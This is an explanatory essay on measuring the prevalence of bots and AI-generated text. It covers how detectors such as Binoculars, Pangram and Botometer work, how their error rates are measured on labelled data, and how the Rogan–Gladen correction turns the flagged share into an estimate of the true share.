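Perplexity alone can mislead, because an unusual prompt leads to unusual text. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this "the capybara problem", after a request to GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector without the prompt assigns the response a high perplexity, which suggests a human author.

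Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for it with a second, closely related language model. It calculates how surprised the scoring model would be, on average, if the second model had chosen each next token. This is the cross-perplexity, again in logarithms:

log cross-perplexity = −(1/*L*) × Σ Σ *Q*(token) × log *P*(token)

*Q* is the second model's probability. The inner sum covers every possible next token, and the outer sum covers the positions in the text. By default, *P* comes from Falcon-7B-Instruct and *Q* from Falcon-7B, two versions of the same open model. The Binoculars score is log-perplexity divided by log cross-perplexity. A low score means the actual words were less surprising than a language model's choices would have been.

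In a simplified example, the sentence is "Capybaras eat grass", each word is one token, and the models assign probabilities to only three possible tokens at each step. Scoring starts with the second word because the first has nothing before it.

| Possible next word | *P* | *Q* | Surprise, −log *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "Capybaras": eat | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| swim | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.20 |
| sleep | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
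| After "Capybaras eat": grass | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| fruit | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.92 |
| soup | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The actual words are "eat" and "grass", each with a surprise of 0.69, so the log-perplexity is 0.69. The expected surprise is 0.4 × 0.69 + 0.4 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 1.08 at the first step and 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.92 at the second. The cross-perplexity is the average of these two values, 1.00, so the score is 0.69 / 1.00 = 0.69.

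Binoculars classifies a text as machine-generated if its score is below 0.901, so it would flag "Capybaras eat grass". Changing the last word to "soup" would raise both the log-perplexity and the score to 1.50, which counts as human. The cross-perplexity would stay the same, because the models make their predictions before seeing the last word. Two predicted words are far too few for a real judgement, and many people might write "Capybaras eat grass".

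In the astrophysicist example, the log-perplexity was 2.20 and the Binoculars score was 0.73, so the log cross-perplexity must have been about 3.0. The text was surprising, but a language model's predictions in the same context would have been more surprising, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-generated.

The method flags text that a language model would be likely to produce, which can include human text that models have memorised. The US Constitution scored 0.76, well inside the machine range, and three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested scored low enough to be classed as machine text. Web pages often reprint laws, licences and well-known quotations, so these errors can inflate counts of AI text online. The version that uses Falcon models also misses much of the AI text in languages those models handle poorly.

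Users can replace the Falcon models in Binoculars with newer ones. *SPADE* (2026) also runs it with pairs from the Llama and Qwen families. But a newer pair does not necessarily work better. Visokay and colleagues tried one Qwen pair and dropped it because it separated human from AI text poorly.

Emi and Spero argue that perplexity methods will struggle as language models improve, because they judge the output of strong models by the probabilities of weaker ones. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars still caught about 90% of the GPT-4 texts in one test set, although neither of the Falcon models it uses is related to GPT-4. But that result is from 2024, and Visokay and colleagues' data suggest that Binoculars misses more AI text on real web pages than in tests. The weakness of supervised detectors is that their developers have to keep supplying them with examples from new models.

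### How much evidence a detector needs

A bot classifier can combine many weak clues. For example, an account may write ordinary sentences but post every ten minutes through the night and follow 5,000 accounts that don't interact with it. If someone copies those sentences onto a web page, a text detector has to classify them without the posting times or contacts.

Text detectors need enough words to work reliably. In *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count*, Masrour explains that Pangram required at least 50 words because the model needs context to make a reliable prediction. The minimum had risen to 75 words by January 2026 (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 3.1*). Binoculars is also more accurate on longer texts, because a few unusual word choices have less effect on an average taken over more words.

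The standard limit for a post on X is 280 characters, or about 50 words, so a researcher would usually have to join several of an account's posts to reach these minimums. The score would then describe the account's writing as a whole, so a person who used a chatbot for only a few posts might pass as fully human. Bot classifiers have similar difficulty with new accounts, which have too little history to show a pattern.

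### Why different kinds of detector help

Two detectors that make unrelated mistakes provide more information together than either does alone. If each misses 30% of AI texts and their misses are independent, 9% of the texts will get past both. If the second detector is a copy of the first, it will miss the same 30% and add no information.

Visokay and colleagues chose Open Pangram and Binoculars partly because they work very differently. They checked for shared false positives by running both on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent.

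The detectors' misses overlapped more, with a correlation of 0.27 on a large collection of AI-generated texts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they miss exactly the same texts. In the example with 30% misses, both detectors would then miss about 15% of AI texts, instead of the 9% expected if their misses were independent. A statistical model that assumes independence would overestimate the probability that pages flagged by neither detector are human, and would tend to underestimate the AI share.

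Visokay and colleagues also considered adding Pangram 4, which *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes as more accurate than its predecessor. Its misses correlated with Open Pangram's at 0.43 on the same collection, which would raise the joint misses in the example to about 18%. Both detectors come from Pangram Labs and may share training data or methods. The team therefore left Pangram 4 out of the estimate and used it only as a check. It flagged two of 20,100 pages from before 2022, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. This supports the view that Open Pangram's early flags were mistakes.

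Agreement between the third and fourth versions of Botometer is weak evidence that an account is classified correctly, because the fourth version contains the third's random forest. Agreement between Botometer and a classifier with different training data and features would be stronger evidence, though both might still miss a kind of bot that neither set of training data included.

### Declared origin

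Researchers don't need a classifier to count bots or AI-generated texts that are openly labeled. X and Mastodon let operators label an account as automated, and the website Botwiki lists openly automated accounts. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues mention a California law, in force since July 2019, that requires bots to disclose that they are bots in certain cases. Counting labeled accounts produces few false positives, apart from people who label themselves as bots for a joke.

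A count of declared bots includes only those whose operators disclose them, either by choice or because the law compels them to. It would include an earthquake-alert bot but probably miss a network that poses as voters, so it gives a minimum for the number of bots. Researchers cannot simply scale it up, because they do not know what fraction of bots are declared, and that fraction probably varies by topic and country.

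A watermark is the closest equivalent in AI-generated text. In one scheme that Emi and Spero describe, the language model favours a set of "green" tokens as it writes. Readers don't notice, but someone who knows which tokens are green can count them. If half of all tokens are green, a 200-token text written without the watermark would have about 100 green ones, give or take 7, and would be very unlikely to have 140.

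Watermarks have an important advantage for measurement because their false-positive rate can be calculated largely from probability theory, whereas researchers must estimate Pangram's or Botometer's from examples of human behaviour. But as Hans and colleagues point out, only someone who controls the language model can add a watermark. Many downloadable models have none, and a second model can remove a watermark by paraphrasing the text. A count of watermarked pages would therefore miss most text from developers that do not use watermarks.

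Provenance data records how a file was made, and software can attach it when a model produces text. It is easier to lose than a watermark, because copying the words into a web page usually leaves the record behind. Developers could also store everything their models write and check web pages against it. This would identify their models' text if nobody had changed it much, but outside researchers would need the developers' cooperation. By themselves, the developers' logs show how much text their models generated, but most of it may never appear on a public page.

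## Building labelled data and testing a detector on it

To learn how often a detector is wrong, researchers run it on labelled data, meaning accounts or texts whose origin they know or assume. Bot researchers mostly had to assume which accounts were bots, but researchers who study AI text can be more certain of their labels, because they can generate machine text themselves and take human text from the years before capable language models. Even so, detectors that did well on test collections have made many more mistakes on real web pages.

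### How bot datasets got their labels

*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) examines 11 public Twitter datasets and identifies 58 papers that used at least one. Many of the labels came from people who looked at each account and decided whether it was a bot. Often the researchers who built the dataset did this themselves, but for twibot-2020 they hired crowdworkers.

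Other teams used shortcuts. For yang-2013, an account counted as a bot if it linked to a site on a public blacklist and as human if it did not. The gibberish-posting accounts in the 2011 Texas A&M study were honeypots, set up only to attract bots, and the accounts they attracted went into caverlee-2011. Some teams bought fake followers from online sellers. Teams often used hashtags to choose which accounts to look at. For example, midterm-2018 contains accounts that used tags such as #2018midterms.

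These shortcuts identify only a proxy for automation. In yang-2013, a person who posts malicious links by hand would count as a bot, and a weather bot would count as human. Bought followers are certainly fake, but they represent only the accounts those sellers were selling.

A platform's suspensions could also serve as labels, but researchers usually can't download an account once the platform has suspended it. When Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues tried to collect one older group of spam accounts for *LOBO* (2018), only one account was left. Old lists of bots therefore lose the accounts that Twitter caught, and so does Twitter's archive of tweets. The literature review *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) still describes current public datasets as scarce and most research as limited to Twitter and English.

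### One question that sorts a dataset

The cresci-2017 dataset, one of the most widely used, contains 3,474 human accounts and 10,894 bots. According to *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), it was the first to show that older classifiers did much worse on "social spambots", which imitate ordinary users. A deep neural network later classified its accounts almost perfectly.

Hays and colleagues tested how much of that success required a sophisticated model. They trained small decision trees, with at most four levels of yes-or-no questions, on each dataset. For cresci-2017, a single question gave 98% accuracy, while labelling every account a bot would have given 76%. A different single question worked just as well.

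One of the two questions was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The researchers took their human accounts from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which a program replied to people who tweeted about earthquakes and asked for details. Anyone who answered was evidently a person. The word therefore reflects how the researchers found these accounts, and would be useless for recognising people anywhere else.

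Other datasets had similar artefacts. In twibot-2020, a rule that checked only whether Twitter had verified the account was 82% accurate, five percentage points below the best published model. The dataset's creators had automatically labelled verified accounts as human. In caverlee-2011, a two-level decision tree reached 91% accuracy, and the account's creation date was an important clue. The honeypots ran for about eight months from December 2009, and few of the spam accounts they caught were more than a month old when collection began.

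A simple rule could also succeed because bots really are simple to recognise. If so, a rule learned from one dataset should work on the others.

### Testing on bots from elsewhere

Hays and colleagues trained random forests on one dataset at a time and tested them on each of the others. For each account, the forests used the number of followers, accounts followed, tweets and, where available, Twitter lists that included it. The team reported balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Most pairs of datasets scored near 0.5. Some scored well below it, which can happen if bots are more active than humans in one dataset and less active in the other.

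The researchers then trained forests on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. The table compares the forests' results with those of the small decision trees, which they trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Dataset | Accounts | Small tree, same dataset | Forest, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| gilani-2017 | 3,431 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| rtbust-2019 | 693 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
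| twibot-2020 | 8,278 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| feedback-2019 | 519 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| stock-2018 | 13,276 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| caverlee-2011 | 41,499 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| yang-2013 | 11,000 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| midterm-2018 | 50,538 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| cresci-2015 | 5,308 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| cresci-2017 | 14,368 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

The forests scored between 0.71 and 0.83 on new accounts from the datasets they had trained on, so their small set of features does not explain the failures. The three best results in the last column are probably inflated, because those datasets share accounts or collection methods with others in the training data.

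Sorting bots into types, as the fourth version of Botometer does, may not solve the problem either. Hays and colleagues took spam bots from seven datasets and trained a small decision tree to predict which dataset each one came from. Its balanced accuracy was 0.75, compared with less than 0.15 for guessing. One group tweeted in Italian, for instance, and another had liked several tweets while most spammers had liked none. A classifier trained on these datasets may therefore learn to recognise these seven groups and miss other spam bots.

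Echeverría and colleagues had already measured this effect one botnet (a group of bots under one operator) at a time, in a test called Leave One Botnet Out. They assembled more than 1.5 million bots in about 20 classes, including 357,000 accounts that tweeted quotations from Star Wars novels. To find human accounts, they started from a real user and traced who that user followed, then who those accounts followed, and so on, assuming that people rarely follow bots.

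Their best classifier was right about 98% of the time when every class was in the training data. They then took 500 bots from each of the larger classes and tested the classifier on each class after leaving it out of training. On average, it detected 58% of the bots in the omitted class. It detected 98% of the "Bursty Bots", which post a few links as soon as they are created and then go silent, but only 0.7% of one group of spam accounts from cresci-2017. The figures for omitted classes are sensitivities, because each of those classes contains only bots.

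A few examples often closed the gap. With eight accounts from that spam group in the training data, the classifier caught 72% of the rest, and with 32 it caught 95%. Examples helped less with bots from a honeypot collection. The classifier caught 80% of them with no examples and 84% with 256. So researchers can quickly learn to detect many botnets once someone has found a few members, but a count of bots may omit almost all of a botnet that nobody has found.

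In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) objected to several of Hays and colleagues' conclusions. They considered it unfair to compare a rule fitted to one dataset with a general-purpose detector. This objection has little bearing on the cross-dataset tests, which don't depend on that comparison. They also pointed out that Hays and colleagues tested only supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled accounts, and not methods that look for groups of accounts acting together. This omission limits how far the results apply.

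They mainly argued that an unbiased, comprehensive bot dataset cannot exist. Bots in the same botnet share traits because they have the same operator and purpose, so any collection of them will look peculiar. To represent all bots, a researcher would have to sample at random from botnets that are trying to stay hidden. If that is right, careless collection is only part of the problem, and no labelled dataset can establish a detector's sensitivity for all the bots on a platform. Researchers need that figure to estimate prevalence from the share of accounts flagged.

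### What AI text has that bots lacked

Researchers can ask a language model for a thousand articles and know that a machine wrote them. They can also match each article to a human one on the same subject, as Emi and Spero did with their synthetic mirrors, which removes the most obvious artefacts. Bot researchers could program their own bots, but those would not show how other operators' bots behave.

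Human text is easier to find too. A page that Common Crawl saved in 2019 cannot contain anything written by ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues used 30 snapshots, from January 2019 to December 2021, as a control period in which they treated every flag as a false positive. GPT-2 and GPT-3 wrote some web text in those years, and counting it as human slightly overstates the false-positive rate, which makes the later estimates of AI text too low. Twitter has no such control period, because researchers already found bots in the earliest counts of its accounts.

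The control pages also come from the same source as the pages the team wanted to measure, and this proved important. They had set each detector's English threshold to flag 1% of the human texts in a test collection. On real web pages from the control period, the rates were higher:

| Control pages | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English only, all | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English only, .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
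| English only, .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English only, 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

The bilingual pages are the most serious problem. They make up about a quarter of the pages in the study, so in a sample of 1,000 pages with no AI text, Open Pangram would wrongly flag about 71 bilingual ones. Binoculars' false-positive rate is lower on longer pages, while Open Pangram's is higher, so neither detector has a single rate that applies to the whole web.

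Bestvater and colleagues used the same Open Pangram model and found that it flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. They used a different threshold, sample and method of extracting text from the pages. An error rate measured in one study therefore may not hold in another, even with the same detector.

### Checking the control pages

The 1,593 control pages that Open Pangram flagged are unlikely to have contained early machine text. Visokay and colleagues checked with Pangram 4, which flagged only two of 20,100 control pages and none of those 1,593.

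On RAID, a large collection of AI-generated texts, Pangram 4 missed only 4% of the texts that Open Pangram caught, so it isn't simply worse at spotting AI text. If the 1,593 pages had been similar AI-generated text, Pangram 4 should have flagged about 1,530 of them. Almost all of Open Pangram's flags were therefore mistakes.

Bestvater and colleagues compared Open Pangram with Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 pages, including recent ones. The two detectors agreed on 96% of the pages, but most pages were human-written, so detectors that flag pages at these rates would agree on about 90% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.61.

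### Sensitivity is harder to measure

The control period can't be used to measure how much AI text the detector misses, because it contains almost no AI text. Visokay and colleagues had to estimate sensitivity from test collections instead, and the result depended heavily on which ones they used. Open Pangram's developers had trained it on part of a collection called EditLens, and it did almost perfectly on the rest of that collection. Its sensitivity to fully AI-generated English was 0.899 with those remaining texts included and 0.725 without them. Using the higher figure would have lowered the estimated share of AI text by about a fifth.

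The texts that Visokay and colleagues removed came from the same collection as Open Pangram's training texts, with the same models and kinds of writing. Open Pangram had not trained on the removed texts themselves, but the similarity was enough to make the test too easy. Bot classifiers have the same advantage when researchers test them on new accounts from a botnet that was in the training data.

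For languages other than English, Open Pangram's sensitivity was 0.363. Pangram 4's was 0.708 on the same texts, so Open Pangram missed detectable signs of AI in some of them. The test collection included German, Russian and Chinese but not French, Spanish or Japanese, and its machine text came from models of about 2023. More than half of the non-English pages in the web sample were in languages that none of the team's validation sets covered, so a single figure for all non-English pages is a rough guess.

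Test collections may badly overstate how well a detector works on real web pages. Binoculars caught 73% of the AI texts in RAID. But when Visokay and colleagues fitted their statistical model to the web data, they estimated that its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate was between −6 and 4 percentage points, depending on the kind of page. On these estimates, Binoculars flagged AI pages about as often as human ones. The estimates depend on the model's assumptions, because nobody knows which pages really contain AI text.

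Researchers can generate as much AI text as they like, but they have to choose the models, prompts and topics. A business filling its website may use another model, supply its own notes and edit the result. The texts in a test collection can therefore differ from those on the web even when every label is correct.

### Human judges

People could label real accounts and pages, if they can tell which are automated or AI-generated. Hays and colleagues note that labellers often agree but may share the same mistakes. Some research finds that people are quicker to call an account a bot if they disagree with its opinions. Teams also sometimes discard accounts that labellers disagree on, so the detector is tested on the easier ones.

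In the experiment that Cresci described, users recognised only 24% of newer bots. Suppose that labellers with the same success rate examine 100 such bots and 100 humans, and make no mistakes about the humans. They would label 24 accounts as bots and 176 as human. Measured against these labels, a detector that flagged only those 24 bots would appear perfect. A detector that correctly flagged all 100 bots and no humans would appear to have a false positive rate of 43%, because 76 of the 176 accounts labelled human are bots.

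Disagreement about definitions can also distort a test. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) argued that the accounts these studies treated as bots were false positives, including large numbers of ordinary people. Cresci and colleagues replied that Gallwitz and Kreil had labelled automated news-headline accounts as human. Botometer counts such accounts as bots, so this labelling would inflate its false-positive rate. Both sides agree that researchers should publish the accounts they classified so that others can check them.

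People can do much better with AI text, at least if they know it well. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read 300 articles in five rounds of 60. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model given the same titles and subtitles wrote the rest.

In the first round, four people who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones, hardly better than chance, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Five people who often used these models for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 3% of the human ones. Over all five rounds, the majority vote of these five experts, who had received no training or feedback, was wrong about only one article in 300.

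Individual experts were less reliable than the majority vote. One caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, which OpenAI released during the study, because that expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. Another flagged 30% of the human-written articles as AI-generated in one round. The majority vote worked well partly because the experts looked for different things, such as stock vocabulary, unnatural quotations or a lack of specific detail.

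The panel's vote misclassified none of the 150 human articles, but a panel with a true false-positive rate of 2% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. The articles were professionally edited American English, and the models are now old. It is unclear whether the same panel would do as well on a plumber's website written with a 2026 model.

Cost limits how widely researchers can use such panels. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article, so having five people read 10,000 web pages would cost about $100,000 at that rate. A few hundred pages would be affordable and would let researchers measure sensitivity on real, recent pages. Crowdworkers with little experience of language models would be no use for this, even if they were confident in their judgements.

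### Tests for a new detector

A new detector should first beat a simple rule on the same labelled data. For accounts, the rule might use the creation date or number of likes, and for text it might use length, formatting or a few common words. If a small decision tree does almost as well as the detector, researchers should look for an artefact in the data before crediting the detector. Collecting more accounts in the same way will not remove the artefact. TwiBot-22 has close to a million labelled accounts, but its size alone does not show that its bots are representative of those on Twitter.

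The developers should also hold out whole groups for testing, since a random selection of accounts or texts will resemble the training data too closely. These groups should include a botnet for bot detection, and both a language model and a type of writing for AI text detection. Russell and colleagues had an unplanned test of this kind when o1-pro was released. GPTZero's sensitivity fell to 77%, from at least 97% in the earlier rounds, while Pangram still caught all 30 articles. The developers should separately test accounts and texts meant to escape detection.

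Researchers should measure false positives on human items from the population they want to study, and report results separately for each language, length and type of site. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's findings on German accounts show why a test in English is not enough. If a detector flags 1% of 10,000 control pages, the margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points, provided the pages are independent. But Open Pangram's false positives cluster on particular sites, so 10,000 pages from 100 sites would give a much less certain result than one page from each of 10,000 sites.

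Finally, several people should check a random sample of the detector's decisions without seeing its scores. Cresci and colleagues recommend that these checkers use published criteria that match the detector's definition of a bot. The sample has to include items the detector did not flag, because checking only flagged items measures precision but not how much the detector missed. Checking enough unflagged items can take a lot of work when bots are rare. On the invented platform of 1,000 accounts, 20 of the 875 unflagged accounts were bots, so a random check of 100 unflagged accounts would find only about two. The researchers should also repeat the analysis with different thresholds.

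## Turning flagged items into an estimated share

A researcher who knows a detector's error rates can use them to estimate the true share of bots or AI text from the share it flags. Epidemiologists make the same correction for imperfect medical tests. Researchers counting bots mostly reported the flagged share uncorrected. Several studies of AI text have applied the correction, though often only for false positives.

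### The correction

Let *F* be the flagged share, *p* the prevalence, *Se* the sensitivity and *FPR* the false-positive rate. In these symbols, the earlier formula for the flagged share is

*F* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × *FPR*

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *F* = *FPR* + *p* × (*Se* − *FPR*). Each extra point of prevalence therefore adds *Se* − *FPR* of a point to the flagged share. Solving for *p* gives

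*p* = (*F* − *FPR*) / (*Se* − *FPR*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for screening tests in 1978, and researchers call it the Rogan–Gladen correction. On the invented platform with 1,000 accounts, the flagged share was 12.5%, the sensitivity 80% and the false-positive rate 5%. The corrected share is (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 10%, which is the true share of bots.

Precision follows from Bayes' rule, which here means dividing the correctly flagged share by everything flagged:

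precision = *p* × *Se* / *F*

If the error rates are right, the corrected share is the same at any threshold. Here are three possible thresholds for the invented platform:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flagged share | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 20% | 27.5% | 35% | 10% |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 12.5% | 64% | 10% |
| High | 50% | 1% | 5.9% | 85% | 10% |

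*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* argues that counting flagged accounts is circular, because researchers who expect many bots will choose a low threshold and find many. This is true of uncorrected counts, which range from 5.9% to 27.5% in the table. The correction partly answers this objection, because sensitivity describes only bots and the false-positive rate describes only humans, so neither depends on how many bots there are. But researchers must measure both rates on accounts like the ones they want to count.

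### When the correction fails

The corrected share can be negative. Suppose a platform has no bots and the detector wrongly flags 5% of humans. A sample of 1,000 accounts should produce about 50 flags, but could easily produce 43. With a sensitivity of 80%, the corrected share would be (4.3 − 5) / 75 = −0.9%. Reporting zero is reasonable for a single sample, but replacing every negative result with zero over many months makes the average too high.

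Dividing by *Se* − *FPR* also magnifies sampling error. The margin of error grows by a third if the gap between the two rates is 75 points, and almost sixfold if it is 17.5 points. The formula is useless when the gap is close to zero, as Visokay and colleagues estimated it to be for Binoculars on real web pages.

A one-point error in the false-positive rate shifts the corrected share by about (1 − *p*) / (*Se* − *FPR*) points, and a one-point error in sensitivity shifts it by about *p* / (*Se* − *FPR*) points. When machine items are rare, accuracy therefore matters more for the false-positive rate than for sensitivity. The usual margin of error does not account for the possibility that the rates come from labelled data unlike the population.

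### How Varol and colleagues reached 9% to 15%

The best-known estimate of the share of Twitter accounts that are bots is a range of the shares flagged as bots, with no correction for detection errors. To produce it, Varol and colleagues monitored about 10% of public tweets for three months from October 2015. They kept English-language accounts that had posted at least 200 tweets in total and 90 during those months, which left about 14 million accounts. The estimate therefore excludes people who use Twitter mainly to read.

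They trained their classifier on two sets of labelled accounts. The first contained about 15,000 bots, caught by a honeypot years earlier, and 16,000 humans. For the second, they took 300 accounts from each tenth of the classifier's score range and had people label all 3,000 from their profiles. The annotators saw examples but had no precise instructions. Pairs of annotators agreed on 75% of the accounts they both labelled, with a kappa of 0.41.

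For each version of the classifier, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on labelled accounts, then counted how many of the 14 million scored above it. Training only on the honeypot accounts produced an estimate of 9%, and training only on the newer ones produced an estimate of up to 15%. The range shows how much the estimate depended on the training data. It is not a margin of error, and the true share could lie outside it.

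The team reported a false-positive rate of 15% and a miss rate of 11% on its labelled accounts. If those rates held for the 14 million accounts, the detector would flag 15% of accounts on a platform with no bots. Correcting for both error rates would change the 15% estimate to zero and the 9% estimate to −8%.

The negative result shows that these rates do not apply to the wider population. Most accounts on Twitter had low scores, but the researchers chose equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring accounts to label. Humans who looked like bots were therefore much more common in the labelled set than on Twitter, which inflated the false-positive rate. When the team weighted its results to match the 14 million accounts, the honeypot-trained classifier agreed with the annotators 86% of the time. That is little better than calling every account human, which would be 85% accurate if 15% were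 bots.

The estimate could also be too low. Varol and colleagues point out that sophisticated bots may have fooled the annotators, which would make even 15% conservative. Without error rates for typical accounts, nobody can tell whether the missed bots outnumbered the wrongly flagged humans.

Other researchers went on to use the 15% as an input. Botometer's developers assumed it when they calculated the tool's "complete automation probability".

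### Botometer at a 15% base rate

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested the third version of Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify:

| Accounts | Bots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the German parliament | 0 | 516 |
| Members of the US Congress | 0 | 502 |
| New bots, mostly openly automated and in English | 928 | 0 |
| German-language bots | 27 | 0 |
| Accounts labelled by Varol and colleagues | 699 | 1,462 |

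The researchers collected a score for every account each day from 3 March to 2 June 2019 and averaged each account's scores. In the whole collection, a randomly chosen bot scored higher than a randomly chosen human about 85% of the time. This probability is the area under the ROC curve, which developers often use to advertise a classifier. It was 0.93 for the US politicians and new bots, but 0.77 for German politicians and the same bots.

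Precision depends on how common bots are, unlike the area under the curve. Bots made up 40% of the test collection, far above estimates for Twitter. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore drew 100,000 accounts from the collection at random, with repeats, so that 15% were bots. They applied a threshold of 0.76, which Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger had used to study the followers of German political parties. At that threshold, 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer caught only 20% of the bots.

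These two figures determine the false-positive rate. Botometer flagged 3,000 of the 15,000 bots. If those made up 59% of the accounts it flagged, it flagged about 5,100 accounts in total, including about 2,100 humans. That is a false-positive rate of about 2.5% among the 85,000 humans. So even when a detector classifies about 97.5% of humans correctly, two-fifths of the accounts it flags can be human.

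The flagged share was 5.1%, a third of the true 15%. Missed bots greatly outnumbered wrongly flagged humans, so a study using this threshold would have found too few bots even though it accused many people. The balance changes as bots become rarer:

| True share of bots | Flagged share | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.1% | 59% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 30% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 8% |
| 0% | 2.5% | 0% |

The true share falls from 15% to 1% in this table, while the flagged share only halves. A small error in the false-positive rate can therefore greatly change the estimate. With the correct rates, the estimated share is (5.1 − 2.5) / (20 − 2.5), or about 15%. A researcher who believes the false-positive rate is 3.5% would instead get (5.1 − 3.5) / (20 − 3.5), or about 10%, and one who believes it is 1.5% would get almost 20%.

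The results were worse when the only humans in the test were German politicians and the bots were the new, mostly English ones. Precision fell to 24% and sensitivity to 10%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 5.6% and a flagged share of 6.3%. The correction is unusable here, because adding one point to the false-positive rate changes the corrected share from 15% to −10%. With only 516 politicians, sampling error alone makes the false-positive rate uncertain by about two points.

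Using Botometer's automation probability instead of its score made little difference. At a cut-off of 0.25, which another published study had used, precision was 55% and sensitivity 29% for the whole collection. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also advise against comparing groups by their overall score distributions, because these can be quite different in datasets with the same share of bots.

The daily scores were unstable. During the three months, 27.2% of the new bots scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another. So did 22.2% of the German bots, 13.9% of the bots that Varol and colleagues had labelled and 7.4% of the German politicians, but only 0.6% of the US politicians. Researchers who collect scores on a single day might get a different list of bots a week later, and error rates measured on one day may not apply on another.

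### Checking the flagged accounts by hand

Error rates also varied greatly between groups of people. Gallwitz and Kreil found that in April 2018 Botometer gave 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter a score above 0.5. By May 2019 the figure was 0.4%, perhaps because the developers had added these accounts to the training data as humans. That month Botometer flagged 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of staff at the German news agency dpa. In an earlier opinion piece, *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, Gallwitz and Kreil reported that it flagged 60 of 515 accounts of German members of parliament. A single false-positive rate cannot correct an estimate from a sample that mixes such groups in unknown proportions.

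Lists of known humans don't show who gets flagged in an actual study, so Gallwitz and Kreil also examined accounts that researchers had counted as bots. Keller and Klinger had reported that the bot share among followers of seven German parties rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. Because Keller and Klinger did not share their data, Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the procedure in May 2019 with the same threshold. Botometer flagged 270,572 of 521,991 followers, or 51.8%.

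They sorted the flagged accounts by score, closely inspected every 2,500th one (109 in all) and found no bots. More than 20% of the accounts had posted only one tweet, including one person who had asked Microsoft for help with her account. Many others had been inactive for months or years. When they created new accounts and posted a single tweet from each, Botometer gave those accounts nearly the maximum score.

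If we treat the 109 accounts as a random sample of the 270,572 flagged accounts, finding no bots among them means that up to about 2.7% of the flagged accounts could still have been bots, with 95% confidence. That would be 7,300 accounts, or 1.4% of the followers. Gallwitz and Kreil's best guess was zero, but they did not inspect any unflagged accounts. Botometer had missed 60.7% of the Botwiki bots in their own test, so there could have been more bots among the accounts it did not flag.

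Gallwitz and Kreil's second audit used a study of tweets about vaccines, whose authors did share their list. Botometer had scored 5.1 million accounts and flagged 197,971, just under 4%. Gallwitz and Kreil selected 132 of the flagged accounts, but 11 no longer existed. They judged that 116 of the remaining 121 were run by people and showed no sign of automation. The account holders included a paediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five accounts used some automation, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs, but none spread vaccine-critical material.

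On these figures, only 4% of the flags were correct. A false-positive rate of just 3.7% is enough to produce this result, because there were so many human accounts. If all 11 missing accounts had been bots that Twitter removed, 12% of the flags would have been correct.

Gallwitz and Kreil also cite a study of tweets about masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which reviewers checked 500 randomly chosen users, whether or not Botometer had flagged them. The reviewers found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29 of the 500. Bots that the reviewers could recognise therefore probably made up less than 1% of the users.

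Audits like this allow researchers to estimate prevalence without borrowing error rates from other data:

*p* = *F* × precision + (1 − *F*) × (share of machine items among unflagged items)

On the invented platform, flagged accounts made up 12.5% of all accounts and 64% of them were bots, which adds 8 percentage points to the estimated share of bots. Among the unflagged 87.5%, 20 of 875 accounts were bots, which adds another 2 points. In the vaccine study, the flagged accounts add less than 0.2 points. If 1% of the unflagged accounts in that study were bots, they would add nearly 1 point, so an audit of only the flagged accounts could miss most of the bots.

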